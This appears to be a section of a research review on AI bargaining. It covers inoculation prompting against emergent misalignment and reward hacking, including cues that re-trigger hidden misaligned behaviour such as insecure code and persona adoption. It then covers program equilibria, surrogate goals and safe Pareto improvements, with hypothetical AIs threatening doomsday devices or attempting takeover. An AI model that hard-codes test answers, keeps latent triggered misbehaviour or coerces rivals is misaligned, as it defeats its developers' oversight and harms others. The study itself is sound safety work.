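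Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same technique. To keep a model from learning to cheat on programming tests, they told it during training to hard-code the expected answers. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from about 7% to between 0.2% and 0.3%. Anthropic has also used the method in training its production models.

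This method could be adapted to spite. A developer who needs competitive games in training could tell the model during those games to care only about beating its opponent, then drop the instruction afterwards. Nobody has reported trying this and then testing the model in a dispute. The closest evidence concerns other traits, and it became less encouraging in 2026.

### What inoculation leaves behind

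A model can learn to show a trait only when some feature of its training data is present, such as a fixed opening sentence. Riché and Warncke call this conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). It can make inoculation look more effective than it is. If the sentence appears in every training example but in none of the tests, the trait may seem to be gone even though the model would still show it if given the sentence.

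To find out how much conditionalisation matters, Riché and Warncke repeated seven earlier experiments with added instructions that had nothing to do with the unwanted trait, such as a remark that honey never spoils. In some cases these instructions reduced the unwanted trait by much of the amount that a real inoculation did, and occasionally by all of it. Real inoculations often suppressed the wanted trait as well. Replacing the one fixed sentence with thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups the unwanted trait also returned. The researchers used fairly weak models and one training run per condition, and they couldn't determine how much of the published effect comes from conditionalisation. They still think inoculation has a real effect when it works well.

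Losing wanted traits would be a particular problem in bargaining. Macé and his co-authors want AIs that punish others when deterrence requires it but have no desire to harm them for its own sake. A method that suppresses both the willingness to punish and the desire to harm would leave an AI that rivals could exploit.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the hidden traits by testing models that seemed safe, then asking the same questions in a form that resembled the training data.

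| Model and training | Cue in the question | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat data | Write the answer as a piece of Python code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | Write the answer as a piece of Python code | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code written for teaching | The answer is for a class | near 0% | 7.1% |

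The last row revises the result of one of the original controls. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code did not fully protect GPT-4.1, though GPT-4o showed almost no effect in the same test. The second row is more reassuring, because only a small but detectable effect of the bad training remained after good training.

Inoculated models could still show the trained behavior when given a prompt surprisingly different from the training instruction. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without any instruction, the inoculated models almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so in 31% of answers. With the original instruction, the inoculated models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character.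 The results varied a great deal between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt left much less of this behavior.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it puts the model into an internal state like the one the inoculation produced. Similarity of wording predicts this only imperfectly, so testers can't rely on it alone to find such cues.

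Suppose a model learns some spite from competitive games, and a developer then removes it by dilution or inoculation. The model could pass every ordinary test but become spiteful again in situations that resemble those games, which might include a high-stakes dispute with a rival. Nobody has demonstrated this for spite, but the experiments on code and advice give reason to expect it. Testers would probably miss it unless they put models into realistic disputes.

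Training a model on its own answers, as most reinforcement learning does, can reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained this way, the exact inoculation prompt brought back misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when it was trained on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts brought back none. The same change also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

Suppressing a bad behavior also doesn't teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studies models that agree with users' false claims, and reports that inoculation rarely got them to reject the false claim and give the right answer. Similarly, a model that negotiates without malice still has to find a settlement.

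### Attempts to close the backdoors

Riché, Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model. They train one adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, then attach it with its weights frozen while they train a second adapter on the real data. Because the first adapter already supplies the trait, the second has less need to learn it. After training, they remove the first adapter and keep the second, so no user can trigger the first with a prompt.

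In three set-ups where ordinary inoculation left backdoors, the researchers found none after using the basic version of the adapter. An automated search for harmful prompts also found nothing new, which they call weak evidence. The adapters also worked on traits that a prompt can't bring out. For example, a model with safety training refuses to produce hate speech even when told to, so an inoculating instruction gives no protection. But an adapter can learn hate speech from examples and then be discarded. The same might hold for spite, if a well-behaved model won't act spitefully on request.

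However, the basic adapter preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. Two variants that adjust the adapter's strength during training preserved more, but some backdoors returned. The adapters gave the best trade-offs on average across all nine set-ups, though the margins of error are too wide to tell by how much.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), keep the instruction but change which examples receive it. They think inoculation fails because every example carries the same instruction, so the model gets no examples of how to behave when the instruction is absent. Their method, stratified inoculation, requires a few examples known to be free of the unwanted trait. It pairs these with various other instructions, including ones that forbid the trait, and gives the remaining examples the usual inoculation instruction.

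In their main experiments, 250 clean examples were enough for a training set of 5,000 when the researchers repeated them to fill a quarter of it. The model then showed the unwanted trait under unrelated or merely similar prompts no more often than a model trained only on clean data. Inoculating a clean example by mistake did little harm, but treating a contaminated one as clean brought the trait back, so it is safer for developers to inoculate any example they are unsure about.

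The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest tying it to a password that a company could block. This would help against curious users but not against someone who controls the model. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, and don't know whether the benefits would last through later reinforcement learning.

A third approach changes the safety data. In *ContextLift* (2026), mixing general safety examples into the bad-advice training data cut misaligned answers from over a third to between 1.9% and 5.6%. But adding one sentence that mentioned the field of the bad advice raised the rate to 58.2% for medicine. Replacing half of the safety examples with adapted copies lowered that to 12.8%, while repeating safety examples didn't help. Stratified inoculation and the method in *ContextLift* both rely on showing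 a model good behaviour in contexts close to those where it learned the bad behaviour. Using this approach to reduce spite would require examples of fair dealing in hard-fought disputes, and few such collections may exist.

### From malice to bargaining

No experiment in this line of work has measured bargaining, and the value of *w* in the models tested is unknown. Most experiments on emergent misalignment score a model's answers to general questions, usually with another AI model as the judge. A model that recommends poisoning a husband is alarming, but it hasn't given up anything to harm a rival, and its answer is little evidence of whether it would threaten one or refuse a fair split.

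In people, spite tends to go with other malicious traits, such as sadism and callousness, and a language model may have learned the same pattern from human writing. If so, a method that prevents a model from developing a malicious character would also reduce spite without targeting it. But these traits might not go together in a model, which could become cruel in conversation and still negotiate sensibly, or the reverse.

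Even if training removed all malice, much of the conflict between AIs would remain. The two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource do so without malice. A loyal delegate might make threats just because its user told it to. Training against malicious personas targets conflict-prone preferences, and wouldn't by itself give AIs better information about each other or better judgement about commitments.

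The experiments are also small compared with the training of current systems. They mostly use a few thousand examples and models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. They also don't test whether an early change in a model's character lasts once the model starts deliberately doing whatever training rewards.

In the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) mostly published work on controlling which traits spread during training, often using stand-in traits such as writing in French or in capital letters. That year it decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, which brings the work closer to its concern with deliberate cruelty, though not necessarily to bargaining. CLR had not yet published its revised agenda when it announced the decision.

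A fairly cheap experiment could start to connect the two. Researchers could repeatedly offer a model with emergent misalignment the chance to give up 1 unit of its own reward to make a rival lose a larger amount. If the model accepts when the rival would lose 3 units but not when it would lose 2, it values each unit of the rival's loss at between one third and one half of a unit of its own reward. Running the same choices before the harmful training, after it, and after inoculation would show whether either changes the model's spite.

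## What can game theory settle before anyone knows how future AIs will be built?

The experiments on spite and malice used particular models and a particular way of fine-tuning them, so a new training method could make their results obsolete. Theorems are less likely to become obsolete this way. A result about agents that can read each other's code holds for any agents with that ability, whether engineers wrote them by hand, trained them as neural networks or built them in some way nobody has thought of yet. But each theorem depends on a condition, and nobody can yet say whether future AIs will meet it.

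In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that lets an AI decide how much to give to other charities and publishes the AI's code. Other donors' systems could then read the code before making their own decisions. Oesterheld thinks most game theorists have neglected such situations because people can't read each other's source code.

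In today's automated markets, the two sides can rarely read each other's code. Trading programs compete for the same money, so their owners hide how the programs work. Bidders in auctions don't publish their rules either, although auctioneers do. Governments are a closer example, because others can read their constitutions, laws and standing policies (such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists) in advance.

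### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players end up with 1 point each, although both would prefer 3.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's code and then makes the choice. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is "cooperate if the opponent's program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Two copies earn 3 each, and a player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1. The economist Preston McAfee described this program in 1984, and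 Moshe Tennenholtz, who coined the term "program equilibrium", proposed it again in 2004.

This equilibrium is fragile because two programmers who both want to cooperate will get 1 each if one of them types an extra space. Checking the code for looser signs that the other program will cooperate isn't much safer. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

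### A program that simulates its opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written:

1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, simulate the opponent playing against this program, and copy its choice.

The first step keeps two copies from simulating each other forever, because each run of the program has a chance *e* of ending the chain. If *e* is 0.05, a chain contains (1 − *e*)/*e* = 19 nested simulations on average, or 20 runs counting the first. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that choice, and so on up to the real move. Both players therefore always cooperate and earn 3 each.

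A player whose program always defects faces cooperation 5% of the time and defection otherwise, so the player's average payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2.

| Opponent's program | Opponent's average payoff | Average payoff to Oesterheld's program |
|---|---|---|
| The same program | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Toss a coin | 2.34 | 2.21 |
| Always defect | 1.2 | 0.95 |

An opponent that defects only occasionally also gets a lower average payoff than one that always cooperates. If it cooperates with probability *q*, its average payoff is 1.2 + 2.75*q* − 0.95*q*², which rises with *q* to 3 at *q* = 1.

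Lowering *e* reduces what a constant defector gets but lengthens the average chain of simulations. At 0.01, the defector gets only 1.04, but the chain averages 99 simulations. With these payoffs, *e* also can't be more than one third, because above that an opponent would gain by defecting occasionally.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. His program does the same in a game played only once, using simulations in place of earlier rounds. Like tit for tat, it has the weakness of cooperating with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway, so it gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting.

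Other researchers have designed programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two copies of such a program can cooperate without either having to wait for the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the derivation. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its own copy. The program's definition guarantees that if P is provable, then P is true, and the proof system can establish this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

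Programmers don't all have to choose the same method, though they may need to agree on some details even when their programs are robust. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that his program and the main proof-based ones cooperate with one another, but one of them, a cautious program called PrudentBot, does so only if it can also prove that its opponent would usually defect against a constant defector. Oesterheld's program defects against a constant defector 95% of the time when *e* is 0.05. A PrudentBot that requires 99% will therefore not cooperate with it, and both will lose most of what they could have gained.

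### More players and less readable code

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others, and *e* is 0.05, each call leads to 1.9 more on average. The tenth level then has about 600 simulations, and the number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, solves this by giving every simulation the same list of random numbers, so they all stop at the same depth.

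The solution works best if the players share a public source of randomness. If each uses its own, two players' simulations may disagree about whether a third player is cheating. The two may then fail to coordinate their punishment, and the third player has a good chance of going unpunished if it cheats only rarely.

Proof-based programs have a different problem, because it may be impossible to prove much about what a large neural network will do. Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proofs as partly a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent, and neither is sure that the mathematics carries over to such beliefs. Simulation requires only that a player can run a copy of its opponent. But a company might hesitate to give a rival a working copy of its negotiator, because the rival could practice against it.

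### Can language models play these games?

Language models can read and write programs, so researchers can now test parts of the theory. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code.

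Models had more trouble with programs that use randomness, such as Oesterheld's. The test was also easier than a real program game, because the opponent was fixed and didn't read anyone's code. But the models tested were well behind the best of late 2026, which can probably read such code better.

The researchers then had copies of the open model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. All three types generally did best against the honest agents, but the other two types exploited the honest agents only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

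The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves. Their cooperation therefore seems to have come mostly from repetition, which can support cooperation even when players know nothing about each other's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest population and a deceptive one were both stable. In the Coin Game, players on a grid gain by collecting coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The plain score-maximisers took over in that game. The researchers describe these end states as approximate program equilibria. But an equilibrium requires that no other program could do better, and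 comparing three types doesn't show that.

These experiments show that models have much of the skill the theory assumes, but not that readable code by itself leads them to cooperate. In an earlier experiment by Hutter, transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle on cooperation. A fairer test of program equilibrium would have models submit programs for a single game with no past moves to copy.

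### Revealing secrets conditionally

An AI's code may also contain secrets its owner has good reason to protect. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied how rivals could share such secrets safely. Their example is another dispute in which a low offer leads to war because country 1 doesn't know how strong country 2's army is.

Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that country 1 gains 10 units from a sneak attack on the weak point and loses 15 from an attack on the other place. If it has to guess, it loses 2.5 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would attack. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

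DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a commitment that covers both what a player reveals and what it does. Country 2 would reveal its secrets only if country 1 had made a matching commitment, which rules out the sneak attack. If country 1 had made any other commitment, country 2 would reveal nothing and punish country 1.

They proved that such commitments make any achievable agreement stable if each player expects at least as much from it as it could get while the others were punishing it. These agreements include every efficient outcome that meets this condition. The result goes beyond an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, in which players couldn't verify each other's secrets and so needed an incentive to report them honestly.

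The two researchers also turned the commitment into a program based on Oesterheld's. It usually checks whether the others disclose and cooperate, but occasionally does both without checking. This leaves a small opening for cheats, who can gain at most

*u* × (1/(1 − *e*)² − 1)

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If *e* is 0.05, the limit is about 11% of that payoff, and if *e* is 0.01 it is about 2%.

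To use such a program, a player would have to show that the code it shares is the code it runs, and sharing the code might give the secrets away. For copies of the AIs that inspect each other instead, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a sealed box that would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything it shouldn't. They acknowledge that today's AI systems and human institutions are neither transparent enough nor good enough at making commitments for the theorem to apply.

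They also warn that a neural network's commitments may be hidden in its parameters. AIs trained separately by different companies might not understand each other's commitments unless the companies had planned for it. So the theorem holds for any architecture, but it may be usable only with some.

### Two kinds of fairness

Commitments that depend on an opponent's code can support many agreements, including lopsided ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one program could insist on cooperating only 60% of the time while the other always cooperates, and defect against any opponent that refuses these terms. The first player would average 3.8 and the second 1.8. The second still does better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so this is an equilibrium too. The theory doesn't predict which deal two AIs will reach, and they may aim for different ones.

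*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) found that two agents may fail to cooperate even if both are trying to be fair. In one of its games, two agents each choose plan A or plan B. If both choose A, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 2. If their choices differ, they get nothing.

An agent that wants the largest total will choose A, since 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. An agent that cares most about whoever ends up worse off will choose B. An agent that wants the largest product of the two payoffs will choose between the plans by tossing a coin that both agents can see. The agents then average 3 and 1.5, and the product is 4.5, compared with 4 under either plan. All three standards are impartial, since none depends on which agent is which, but two agents that follow different standards may get nothing.

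The researchers trained agents in pairs and then matched them with agents from other training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, which have one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically also cooperated with these new partners. In two games with several fair outcomes, they did slightly worse with new partners that had the same standard of fairness and much worse with those that had a different one. In an uneven version of the Coin Game, some agents treated an opponent's attempt at fairness as cheating and punished it.

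Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several standards and can switch when an opponent seems to be following another one. These agents failed to coordinate only when the two sides had no standard in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If the first agent accepts both plans and the second accepts only B, they end up with B, and the first gets 2 instead of 4. That is still better than nothing, but as in the game of chicken, the stubborn side does better, so each developer would rather the other's agent were the flexible one.

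The experiments used very simple games, and the agents knew each other's rewards, which real rivals often wouldn't. Developers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a standard in advance, but they may already disagree about which standard is fair, and each will probably find the one that favours its own side more convincing.

### Should researchers assume an equilibrium?

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni explains why we may learn little about harder disputes from cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He distinguishes collective action problems, in which everyone prefers the same alternative and only needs a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, in which the parties want different things. More capable AIs may find it easier to solve the first kind, but they are not guaranteed to solve the second.

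In 2026 DiGiovanni argued that researchers who study bargaining between AIs should stop assuming that the AIs will play an equilibrium. To play one, the AIs would have to predict each other's commitments correctly, but an AI may have the same reason as Bob not to look at its rival's commitment before making its own.

Some game theorists have proved that rational players who learn from experience will end up in equilibrium. DiGiovanni objects that a rival's past choices depended on its beliefs about others at the time, which have probably changed since. He also expects rational agents to fall into several clusters, with agents predicting members of their own cluster much better than outsiders.

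DiGiovanni's criticism also applies to the 2023 theorem he proved with Clifton. That theorem uses a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which players may be uncertain about each other's secrets but still respond correctly to each other's strategies. He now considers allowing for that uncertainty insufficient, because AIs are likely to misjudge each other's strategies.

There is also little evidence that the rules of a game are enough to predict how different bargainers will play it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive offers, though others often rejected them. People and language models earned similar totals, but the models bargained more conservatively. The study didn't directly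 test equilibrium play, but a forecast based only on the rules would have missed these differences.

The criticism weakens equilibrium much more as a prediction than as a design tool. If two companies can talk beforehand, they can agree to use compatible programs, and the theorems then show that neither has anything to gain by secretly switching. That guarantee doesn't extend to rivals that build their AIs separately and have reasons to remain ignorant of each other's plans. Tools that make promises believable may also make threats believable.

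For rivals of this kind, DiGiovanni proposes modelling each AI as a single decision-maker facing an uncertain world that includes the other AI. Researchers would ask what each AI could plausibly believe about the other, and which commitment would look best given those beliefs. They might study which demands stand out as natural, or which beliefs training tends to favour. This approach gives less definite answers than a theorem, but it allows for two capable AIs that guess reasonably about each other and still make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni's main hope for limiting the damage in such cases is safe Pareto improvements.

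## How could rivals make conflict less harmful without giving up their demands?

Rivals who can't agree how to divide something may still agree on a less destructive way to settle the dispute. In Fearon's dispute over 100 units, each side can expect 30 from a war. If both promised to toss a coin for the whole 100 instead, each could expect 50. Neither side would have to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of a fair split, because the coin toss would replace only the war.

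In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé suggest a more general version for unevenly matched opponents. Two delegates who would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting it as the war would have, or they could simulate the war and abide by the result. As historical precedents, DiGiovanni cites single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. He acknowledges that these differ from the case of AI in important ways.

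### What makes an improvement safe

A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits at least one party and harms none. Rivals may find it hard to agree on one because they disagree about what would happen without it. Suppose that in a game of chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 5 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 9. A driver who expects to win 5 would lose out by agreeing that both will swerve. If both drivers expect to win, no agreement will satisfy them, because they would need 10 between them and can get at most 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that asking the drivers what they expect may not help, since each could gain by pretending to be confident of winning.

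A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids this problem because it leaves nobody worse off however the parties would have bargained without it. DiGiovanni's general definition starts with a list *p* of the parties' original strategies. An SPI is a transformation *f* that replaces *p* with new strategies *f*(*p*), such that

*u*<sub>i</sub>(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) for every party *i* and every *p* in a set P

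where *u*<sub>i</sub> is party *i*'s payoff and P contains all the ways of bargaining under consideration. DiGiovanni and his co-authors also require that at least one party does strictly better for at least one *p*.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's original theory, delegates play a game for the parties, who can't say how likely any outcome is. But the parties can change the game, for example by telling their delegates to value the outcomes differently. The theory compares the old game with the new one by making two assumptions:

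- Delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that does worse than some other action whatever the opponent does. Removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- Delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs. Changing the scale means multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

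If every outcome of the new game is at least as good for everyone as the matching outcome of the old one, nobody can lose by switching, assuming players treat games with the same structure the same way. That assumption is natural for ideal players, but people often respond to how a choice is presented, and AIs trained on human writing might do the same.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the same reasoning to "safe improvements", where one game always turns out better than another by some chosen standard. That standard might be that of someone outside the game, such as the person who designs its rules.

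### Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

Surrogate goals apply this idea to threats. In Baumann's example, Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice could protect her life, though not her money, as follows:

1. Before Bob threatens her, Alice chooses something she doesn't care about, such as a worthless vase.
2. She binds herself to give in to threats against the vase as often as she would give in to equally credible threats against her life.
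3. She lets Bob verify this.
4. Bob threatens the vase, because this is just as likely to get him the money and slightly cheaper to carry out.
5. If Alice refuses to pay, Bob smashes the vase and Alice lives.

Baumann compares the surrogate goal to a "honeypot" that attracts threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, independently considered a similar idea.

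DiGiovanni calls Alice's policy concession-equivalent. This means she gives in to a threat against the vase as often as she would to an equally credible threat against her life, if Bob would lose α times as much by killing her as by smashing the vase. Suppose Bob demands 30 units and Alice refuses a fifth of the time. Bob would lose 10 units by killing her, and Alice would lose 100. He would lose 9 by smashing the vase, and she would lose nothing, so α is 10/9, or about 1.1.

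| | Threat against Alice's life | Threat against the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's average gain | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 9 = 22.2 |
| Alice's average loss | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44 | 0.8 × 30 = 24 |

Both do better, but Alice still pays four times out of five, because her surrogate goal protects her only from the harm that follows when extortion fails. If Bob fully trusts her policy, α only needs to be slightly above 1. If he suspects that she will ignore threats against the vase, a larger α can compensate him for the risk. DiGiovanni calls this SPI approximate because Bob may raise his demands very slightly now that failure is less bad for him.

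Alice only has to respond as if she loved the vase; she doesn't have to start loving it. But an AI that really changed its goals might convince others more easily, because they could check the new goal instead of how the AI would respond to every possible threat. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether this would work.

The plan also depends on Alice knowing roughly how much Bob would lose by carrying out each threat. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies private information about such losses as a key obstacle. His *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much he would lose, for instance in reputation, by carrying out each threat. In this model, a surrogate goal can weaken the target's bargaining position.

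For example, suppose Alice refuses four times out of five. Bob would lose 2 units on average by threatening her life (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10), so he leaves her alone. Alice thinks he would lose 9 units by smashing the vase, but he would really lose 5. He would then gain 2 units on average by threatening the vase, so he now has a reason to threaten her. If he would lose 15 units by smashing it, he would never threaten it, and the vase would give Alice no protection.

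### Keeping the demands but changing the fallback

Rivals can use renegotiation programs, which bargain exactly as the parties originally intended but offer a less harmful fallback if bargaining fails. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor, and each submits a program to a central server. AI A's program demands a 50% share for A's values whatever happens. AI B's program demands 80% for B's and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so bargaining fails and the device goes off.

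Each AI could instead submit a program that does the following:

1. Check whether the other side's program renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the original program.
2. If it does, make the original demand anyway.
3. If the demands clash, propose a fallback. Here, both sides propose to attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices.
4. If the proposals match, carry out the fallback. Otherwise, follow the original programs.

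A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so they fail to agree. They then fight for control, which both prefer to the doomsday device. B's original threat still applies to any rival that won't renegotiate.

Like a program equilibrium, this procedure requires programs that can read each other's code. But the two sides don't have to predict each other's demands correctly, since the procedure is meant for cases in which they have guessed wrong.

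### How a softer fallback can backfire

A fallback can leave everyone worse off if it leads the parties to demand more. Suppose an agreement is worth 50 to each side, conflict is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that their demands clash and lead to conflict. Each side expects 0.9 × 50 = 45. Replacing conflict with a fallback worth 30 to each side raises this to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48. But both sides now have less to lose from a clash, so they may demand more. If their demands then clash half the time, each side expects only 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 30 = 40. The fallback leaves both sides worse off once it pushes the chance of a clash above 25%.

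Economists call this moral hazard, as when people with insurance take more risks. The fallback still meets the definition of an SPI, because each side would expect only 25 without it if their demands still clashed half the time. The definition compares each strategy with a softened version of itself, so a fallback can qualify even if knowing about it leads the parties to choose more aggressive strategies.

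This can happen even to perfectly rational players. In one equilibrium of the game of chicken above, each driver dares with probability 1/6 and gets about 2.67 on average. If padding on the cars reduces the loss from a crash from 9 to 3, the probability of daring in this equilibrium rises to 1/3. Crashes become four times as common, and each driver's average falls to about 2.33.

A party that anticipates this will join an SPI only if it can be confident that joining won't lead to higher demands. DiGiovanni suggests two conditions that might give it this confidence:

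- Participation independence: an AI makes the same demands as it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part in the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: an AI makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side wouldn't take part.

Suppose an AI expects most rivals to accept a fallback, so it raises its usual demand from 50% to 60%. It satisfies participation independence because it demands 60% from every rival, including those that refuse the fallback. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% from a rival it knew would refuse. With such a rival, there is no fallback to limit the harm if the higher demand leads to conflict. If that demand raises the chance of conflict from 10% to 50%, each side's expected payoff falls from 45 to 25.

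Foreknowledge independence would prevent this, but it is harder to achieve because it also applies to decisions made long before a dispute. In Oesterheld's example, a person's plan to have an AI with surrogate goals manage their resources in 20 years changes many of the decisions they make before then, including how to train AI systems. DiGiovanni isn't sure that foreknowledge independence is necessary and regards both definitions as provisional.

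Vojtech Kovarik, whom DiGiovanni cites, objects that the usual framing of SPIs is unrealistic because SPIs work fully as intended only if the parties otherwise behave as if SPIs didn't exist. In his example, armed bandits rob a merchant's caravan, which gives in, and each side gets a payoff of 3. If the bandits came unarmed and the caravan still gave in, there would be less damage and each side would get 4. But the merchant could then order the caravan to resist, which would give the merchant 9 and the bandits −1, so bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons.

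The merchant could prove that the caravan's orders were fixed before the bandits agreed to disarm. That would remove the bandits' immediate worry, but the merchant might have chosen tougher guards years earlier because SPIs had become common. Such a change could be unconscious and hard to detect. Kovarik concludes that SPIs will work in some settings but not others, which seems right.

An AI may make less reckless demands if it adopts a surrogate goal before setting them, because it then cares about the threats they could provoke. If it sets its demands first, it has nothing at stake when it chooses them.

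### Would each side choose to renegotiate?

A party might also refuse to renegotiate because it fears losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and his co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, it has nothing to fear. They compared a party's original program with a version that adds a fallback:

- If the opponent's program doesn't renegotiate, both versions act in the same way.
- If the opponent's program proposes a different fallback, both versions again lead to the same outcome.
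- If the opponent's program proposes the same fallback, the version with the fallback does at least as well, because the fallback is no worse for either side than the original outcome.

The party therefore never loses by adding the fallback, as long as opponents don't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. If the party expects to do equally well with or without the fallback, the proof assumes it adds one.

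The assumption that opponents won't punish renegotiation is the weakest part of the argument. DiGiovanni defends it by supposing that A offers a fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against parties that use SPIs. If B bargained harder, it would lose the fallback that made doing so safe, so A shouldn't expect it to. But B may not examine A's program closely enough to discover this condition, just as an AI may prefer not to look at a rival's commitment before making its own. B might then demand more from anyone who uses SPIs.

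Oesterheld points out a gap in the justification for his own theory. An SPI may be better for everyone than a particular default, but the parties could have other options. In a made-up example, a party expects 45 from its default, 48 from an SPI, and 55 from giving its delegate a more stubborn goal. The SPI's advantage over the default is then no reason to choose it.

The renegotiation result partly closes this gap. A party can add a fallback to any program, including one that pursues the stubborn goal, so it doesn't have to choose between a hard line and an SPI. This argument still depends on the assumption about punishment. Oesterheld suggests dividing the decision into stages, so that a party first adopts a surrogate goal and only then considers other commitments.

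### A floor under the losses

The parties also have to agree on a fallback. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and choosing the fallback can resemble the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues illustrate it with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, and the second is worth 1 to the first user and 3 to the other. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get 0. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, each might insist on it again as the fallback.

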